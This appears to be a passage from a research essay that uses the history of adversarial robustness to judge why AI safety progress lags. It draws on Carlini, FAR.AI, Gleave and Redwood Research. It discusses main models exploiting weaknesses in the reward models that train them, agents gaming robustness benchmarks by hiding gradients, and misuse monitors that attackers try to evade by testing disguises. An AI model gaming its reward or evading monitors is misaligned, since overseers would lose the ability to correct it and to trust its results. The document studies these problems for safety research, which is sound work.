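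If the set of real defences still had 51 members in July, 37% is about nineteen. People had broken a little over thirty peer-reviewed defences in all the years before. The comparison overstates the agents' results, because people may have already broken some of the nineteen, and because the team warns that a success on the benchmark does not settle whether the original defence works, since the team may have run it with poor settings or in a simplified form. Even so, a few months of model development had produced a tool that could do a noticeable part of the work that only a handful of specialists used to do. The models in the table are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

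### Agents that build defences

Breaking a defence suits an agent because the result is easy to score. Building one is harder to score, because an agent told to raise a network's accuracy under AutoAttack could do so by hiding the gradient in a way AutoAttack misses. People hid gradients by accident for years, and an agent that tries thousands of variations and keeps the best-scoring one would do it more often.

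The remedy would be to set other agents to attack each new defence. How much this helps depends on how good the attackers are. Suppose that nine in ten new defences do not work, and that an attacking agent breaks 37% of those. Out of 100 defences, 67 survive the agent, and 57 of the survivors still don't work. An author who reports that a defence withstood the agent has told readers very little. If the agent breaks 95% of the bad defences, only about 14 or 15 survive, and 10 of them are good. At that point an afternoon of computing would do more to screen new papers than reviewers managed between 2017 and 2020. (The 37% is only a stand-in here, since the benchmark does not separate bad defences from good ones.)

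There is no sign yet that agents have improved robust image classifiers, and in April 2026 the CIFAR-10 record still dated from 2024. The work begun so far is mostly about language models. Among the August 2026 papers that Waseda University lists, *CAITLYN* examines whether agents can write defences against new prompt injections without human help, and *SysEvolve* describes a system in which attack and defence develop together.

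## What the record says about each explanation

Nicholas Carlini and the research nonprofit FAR.AI have both used the history of adversarial robustness to give alignment researchers much the same advice, which is to avoid plans that work only if somebody builds robust models. Neither asks whether money or good tests determine how fast a safety field advances, so comparing the resource, verifiability and difficulty explanations requires going beyond their claims.

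### Carlini's advice

In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers that their problem looked like his field's, only harder. It is easy to get a language model to refuse a dangerous request once, but much harder to get it to refuse every phrasing of that request.

He thought they would have trouble even stating their goal. Nobody has written a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that function wouldn't be enough for an automatic attack, which needs a score that rises gradually as it gets closer to success. Researchers use stand-ins, such as the probability that the model starts its answer with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", but a model might give the instructions without ever starting that way.

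Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, since an image can have a million continuous numbers and a prompt may have only a thousand words. Even if text were easier to defend, his bigger concern was verifiability, because nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

He advised choosing a problem that doesn't include adversarial examples. A plan that needs a monitor to flag every harmful answer, whatever an attacker types, is at least as hard as a version of the robustness problem, because building the monitor would solve that version. A rule that an AI agent cannot send email until its user clicks "approve" is different, because the rule still holds when someone fools the agent. His comparison, "You all have a harder problem and maybe less time," is in the part of the talk that Willison (2024) reproduced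 on his blog.

Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, make the related argument that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully scoped, formal problems, they have little hope with the vaguer problems of securing language models. This follows only if the vaguer problems are harder in every way that matters, and Carlini's answer about text suggests that they may not be. Rando and colleagues still recommend working on small, well-defined problems to understand why models fail. That is compatible with Carlini's advice, which is about what a safety plan should depend on.

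### Systems that supervise other systems

FAR.AI begins its argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* with the fact that most alignment proposals use one AI system to train or check another. In the most common method, people compare a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model.

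This training resembles an attack on an image classifier. The attacker searches for a picture that the classifier gets wrong, and the training process searches for answers that score well, including ones that the reward model overrates. FAR.AI reports that reward models give high scores to gibberish. Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its starting point.

FAR.AI rated several proposals by how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how much it would gain by doing so. It describes the ratings as subjective.

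| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI systems to help people judge answers they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Letting an imitation of a person consult copies of itself, then training on the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Imitating people directly | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
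| Auditing a finished system with automatic tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

One response would be to make the helpers robust, but FAR.AI preferred to look for alignment methods that tolerate helpers with weaknesses, which it calls fault-tolerant alignment. It reasoned that robustness research had made only modest progress despite a lot of attention, while few people had worked on fault tolerance. FAR.AI therefore used the record as evidence about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

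Its suggestions include keeping the main system from querying its helpers and using several helpers of different kinds, so that one may catch a problem another misses. Developers could also regularly return the main system to an earlier version and continue its training with the current version of the helper. The helper then only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly. If the retrained system behaves differently from its predecessor, the predecessor may have been exploiting the helper. Even when there are several helpers, they may all fail together. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, and *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* considers it plausible that different models share the same failure modes.

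FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness is solved before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution), a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved. It set a low bar for "solved", requiring only that nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. It acknowledged that the research so far is inconclusive, because most of it concerns today's models and small changes to images.

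### Sufficient, necessary or helpful

In their strong forms, the resource explanation is that enough resources guarantee fast progress, and the verifiability explanation is that a good enough test does. A single field that progressed slowly despite having one of these would refute the corresponding explanation. If adversarial robustness had both, its slow progress also refutes the view that the two together guarantee fast progress.

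Even if this history shows that resources and good tests are not sufficient for fast progress, both might still be necessary for it in alignment. They might also help without being necessary, since robustness could have advanced even more slowly with half the researchers and no AutoAttack. The history therefore doesn't weaken the case for a government spending more on alignment or a researcher building better tests, but neither can assume that such a measure will bring a solution quickly.

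The record can make the strong explanations less probable, but it cannot refute either outright, because both depend on what counts as "enough". The robustness field had more people and a better test than alignment research, but it had less money and computing power than capabilities research, and its test could only show failure.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of each possible explanation. It multiplies each explanation's initial probability by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

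All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that somebody starts with a probability of 0.4 that a shortage of resources is the main reason why safety research is slow, 0.4 that poor verifiability is, and 0.2 that difficulty is. This person thinks that slow progress in robustness had a probability of 0.2 on the resource explanation, because the field seemed to have plenty of people. The figure is 0.15 on the verifiability explanation, because failures were easy to show, and 0.8 on the difficulty explanation. The probability of the difficulty explanation then becomes

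$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.4\times0.2+0.4\times0.15+0.2\times0.8}=\frac{0.16}{0.30}\approx0.53$$

The resource and verifiability explanations fall to 0.27 and 0.20. But if the field was badly underfunded compared with capabilities research, the resource explanation predicts slow progress. Raising the probability of slow progress under that explanation from 0.2 to 0.6 puts it ahead again. One can do the same for the verifiability explanation by supposing that the test was much worse than it looked and raising the corresponding probability from 0.15 to 0.5.

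| Assumption | Resources | Verifiability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the record | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The field had enough resources and a good test | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| The field was underfunded | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| The test was poor | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Both were inadequate | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The person in the last row has learned very little from the record. If adversarial robustness had both of alignment's handicaps, it is just another example of a field with both.

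A reader who starts with different probabilities can still use the ratios. On the first set of assumptions, slow progress is four times as probable under the difficulty explanation as under the resource explanation, so observing it multiplies the odds in favor of difficulty by four. With the starting probabilities used here, the resource explanation ends up more probable than the difficulty explanation whenever the probability of slow progress under the resource explanation is above 0.4.

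The calculation assumes that only one of the three explanations is true, though a field can be short of money, hard to check and difficult all at once. It is mainly useful for showing that the answer depends on how well resourced the field was and how good its test was.

### How much resources would have changed

The field's limited computing and staff give the resource explanation some support. Training the record CIFAR-10 network of 2024 took about a ten-thousandth of the computing that Meta used for its largest language model that year, and at most a few hundred people were building defences. Adding resources also improved results. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites experiments in which deeper networks and extra unlabelled images raised robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Nearly all the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2020 came from more training images.

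Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, tested the idea on language models. He noted that some problems had gone unsolved through more than a decade of research and were then solved with computing power and data. His team took models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights and trained them on yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam. An attacker could add a short string to the end of each text, and the attack succeeded if the model's answer changed from right to wrong, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful.

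Larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, the attack's success rate fell from about 90% to 10% as the models grew nearly a thousandfold, but on some other tasks size made little difference. Adversarial training worked more predictably. Doubling the compute used for it roughly doubled the compute an attacker needed to reach the same success rate.

The defender has to spend orders of magnitude more than the attacker. If the ratio were 1,000 to 1 (an invented figure), a developer would have to spend \$10 million on training to make an attack cost \$10,000. A large company could afford that, but a hostile government could easily afford the attack. Gleave concludes that attackers still have the advantage and that model size does little to change this, though he also calls adversarial training "low hanging fruit" for big developers.

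The scaling law that Bartoldson and his co-authors fitted in 2024 allows a rough estimate of what more computing would have achieved on images. According to the formula, the part of the loss that scale can reduce was about 0.14 for their record network. With the best split between a larger network and more pictures, this part shrinks in proportion to computing raised to the power −0.117. A run 10,000 times as large, about the size of Meta's, would multiply it by

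$$10{,}000^{-0.117}\approx0.34$$

The loss would fall by about 0.09. Robust accuracy would rise by three quarters of that, or about seven points, to between 80 and 81%, still about ten points below the estimate for people. The calculation extrapolates the formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to and assumes the same image generator.

It also assumes that the method stays the same. More money could have paid for more researchers as well as more computing, and one of them might have found a better method. The leaderboard gives little support for this, because the 40 networks from 2021 and 2022 hardly raised the record, and the gains of 2023 relied on other people's image generators. That reliance indirectly supports the resource explanation, since capabilities spending paid for much of the progress in robustness.

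Resources seem to have helped, but each gain took a large and growing amount of them. That would put the figure for the resource explanation somewhere between the example's 0.2 and 0.6. Whether the resource explanation ranks above the difficulty explanation depends on where in that range the figure falls, and we can't tell that from the record.

### How good the test was

Supporters of the verifiability explanation also have a good reply, which is that the robustness field had a worse test than its reputation suggests. A failed attack did not prove that a defence worked. Inventors tested their defences badly for years, and few outsiders checked them. The test also measured only a proxy, resistance to small pixel changes, which Rando and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Researchers chose this proxy because it let them compare methods, even though real attackers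 do not limit themselves to small changes.

If bad testing had been holding the field back, progress should have sped up once AutoAttack and RobustBench made good testing routine, but record accuracy rose more slowly afterwards. If the obstacle had been that tests can show only that a defence fails, certified defences should have advanced faster than others, because a proof shows success as well as failure. Their accuracy rose at about the same pace as that of other defences.

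The proxy doesn't explain the slow rise in scores any better. Resisting only small pixel changes is easier than resisting every kind of attack, so scores on the proxy should have risen faster than robustness in general. The proxy does explain why a network at the top of the leaderboard was of little use to a company whose attackers crop and mirror their pictures.

Bad testing may still have slowed the field indirectly, by wasting researchers' work. Suppose that 80 people were building defences full time around 2018, and that two thirds of them were working on ideas that a proper test would have rejected. Fewer than 30 were then adding anything that lasted. An outsider who counted all 80 would see a well-staffed field making slow progress, and would miss the effect of bad testing. If so, bad testing and a shortage of useful researchers partly overlap as explanations, since better tests would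 get more people doing useful work without new hiring.

The evidence for the claim that a good test is sufficient for fast progress is weaker than the evidence for the claim about resources. Researchers obtained better tests twice, once with AutoAttack and once with certificates, and progress did not speed up either time, although computing, data and the number of researchers also changed. The claim that tests help has much stronger support, because far fewer false results survived after 2020. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* points out that people have found jailbreaks that no automatic search had found, and concludes that researchers may not know how to test a language model's robustness. Bad checking could therefore harm alignment research more than it harmed image research.

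### What "difficult" explains

Carlini gave difficulty as one possible reason for the plateau. Researchers had allowed the attacker to see the whole model and change any pixel, which may have made the problem too hard. A defended network has to classify every permitted version of a photograph correctly, and the human raters in 2024 did not manage that either.

But difficulty is too easy an explanation, because people can apply it to any slow field after the fact. Its high figure of 0.8 in the example comes mostly from how people define difficulty, and is justified only if there are signs of difficulty other than the slow progress itself.

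The scaling law directly measures how steeply the computing needed for improvement rises, and it correctly predicted the results of runs that researchers had not used to fit it. In Go, the same program on the same hardware became superhuman at playing but stayed easy to trap. Yudkowsky's 2018 prediction that extra computing would not be enough has also held up so far, although nobody has tried anything close to the most computing feasible.

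The human raters' scores are also evidence against the strongest version of the explanation. They are still about 17 points higher than the best network's, which shows that much better performance is possible. The difficulty of robustness comes at least as much from current methods as from the problem itself.

Difficult problems also get solved. FAR.AI compares robustness with cryptography, where for thousands of years people wrote ciphers and others broke them. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, remains secure, so the long history of broken ciphers did not mean that a lasting one was impossible. Partly because of this precedent, FAR.AI gives a 45% chance that robustness will be solved after transformative AI. It also expects spending on robustness to grow by orders of magnitude once much of the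 economy depends on vulnerable systems, so resources matter a good deal in its forecast.

### Whether progress was slow

Somebody could object that there is no lag to explain. Robust accuracy rose from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10 in six years and more than doubled on ImageNet in five. That would be good progress in many sciences.

The resource and verifiability explanations are about why safety research trails capabilities research, however, so the natural comparison is with ordinary image classification. In 2017 Mądry and his co-authors trained an ordinary network that misclassified 4.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the best ordinary classifier now misclassifies 0.5%. Ordinary error therefore fell to about a tenth, while robust error fell to about half, from 56% to 26%. (Others may already have beaten 4.8% in 2017, which would make the contrast smaller.)

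Results on ImageNet are similar. AlexNet labelled 62% of unaltered photographs correctly in 2012, according to FAR.AI. The best accuracy claimed under adversarial attack by 2024 was also about 62%, which put robust classifiers about twelve years behind ordinary ones.

Progress was also slow by the field's expectations. In his talk, Carlini showed the rise in robust accuracy up to 2020 and said it had made him fairly optimistic. If that trend had continued to 2024, robust accuracy would have reached something like 90%, but the record that year was 73.7%.

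Robustness looks even worse when compared with computer security. FAR.AI grants that most major operating systems almost certainly have a flaw that would let an outsider take control, but most attackers can't find one. It calls exploiting machine-learning systems "often alarmingly easy". Griffin defines a lag as the systems that need a solution arriving before the solution does. By that definition, robustness has lagged since companies first put image classifiers into products.

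### How much one field can show

A better objection is that adversarial robustness is only one field and may be unusual. To include this in the Bayesian example, suppose there is an even chance that the pace of robustness research depended on something irrelevant to alignment, such as the geometry of pictures. Suppose also that, in that case, slow progress had a probability of 0.4 whichever explanation of alignment's lag is true. Averaging this with the original figures gives slow progress a probability of 0.30 under the resources explanation, 0.275 under verifiability and 0.60 under difficulty. The final probabilities of the explanations are then 0.34, 0.31 and 0.34. Difficulty has risen from 0.20, but no explanation is clearly ahead.

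Selection bias weakens the evidence further. Alignment researchers discuss adversarial robustness because it is well known for disappointing results. If someone picks the most notorious of ten safety-related fields, that field will be slow whichever explanation is right. Cryptography also had capable attackers and a one-sided test, and it produced a lasting standard, but people cite it less often in this discussion.

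Go programs, certified defences and safeguards on language models are not three more independent cases, because they use similar networks and often the same people studied them. Judging between the explanations properly would require histories of fields that had money but no good test, and of fields where the reverse was true. Nobody seems to have collected such histories for AI safety.

### Whether alignment needs worst-case guarantees

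Some alignment researchers deny that this history has much to do with their work. One complaint is that papers on small pixel changes claimed for years to help with AI safety and hardly ever did. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* answers that adversarial examples matter even if nobody ever attacks a classifier, because they reveal how little people understand the systems they build. That is a reason to study adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that an alignment plan has to eliminate them.

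A more specific criticism of FAR.AI's argument is that a reward model only has to be roughly right about the kinds of answers the main model is currently giving, not withstand every possible attack. If the main model finds a mistake and exploits it, people see the bad answers and mark them down, and the reward model learns from this. On this view, poor robustness only raises the number of human judgements that developers must pay for, and this number seems to be falling as models improve.

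The reply is that the number of corrections could grow far beyond what anyone can pay for if each trick needs its own, as each variation of the ring trap did in Go. People also have to notice the bad answers, which gets harder as systems do work that people cannot judge. Whether the critics are right therefore depends on how well corrections generalise in models much more capable than today's, which nobody has measured.

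FAR.AI itself gives an example in which robustness matters little. A self-driving car gets one point for arriving and loses ten for crashing. A flaw in its reward model also gives it three points for circling the block when the road signs have certain stickers on them. An attacker can use the stickers to waste the passengers' time but cannot make the model reward crashing. A guarantee that covers only catastrophes might be much easier to give than one that covers every error.

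Misuse may not require robust models either. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes a set of safeguards around a model and judges this considerably easier than making the model very robust. The reasoning is easiest to see in numbers, which are again invented. If a would-be terrorist needs 200 answers from a model, and monitoring catches each request with a probability of only 2%, the chance of catching this person at some point is

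$$1-0.98^{200}\approx0.98$$

A monitor that misses 98% of dangerous requests would be worthless by the standards of RobustBench, but it would nearly always catch someone who had to make 200 such requests, provided the chances of catching each one are independent. A person who has found a disguise that always fools the monitor can use it for all 200, so the company also has to stop people from testing disguises until they find one. Redwood Research notes that none of this helps with models whose weights are public, because people can run them without going through a company. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have protected users but object that outsiders cannot test them properly, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

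Carlini argued that even people who worry only about accidents should care about attackers, because if someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, chance will not do it either. This is correct, but it shows that robustness is sufficient for safety, not that it is necessary. A model that an attacker can fool may still never go wrong by accident. Random noise, for example, almost never fools an image classifier. The distinction between attacks and accidents disappears when something inside the system searches for weaknesses, whether that is a training process that rewards high scores or a capable model with aims of its own. FAR.AI's case is about these situations and is strongest in them.

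If most alignment plans don't need worst-case guarantees, slow progress on robust classifiers is weaker evidence about how difficult alignment is. It remains just as relevant to the strong forms of the resource and verifiability explanations, because those are claims about how money and good tests affect safety fields in general.
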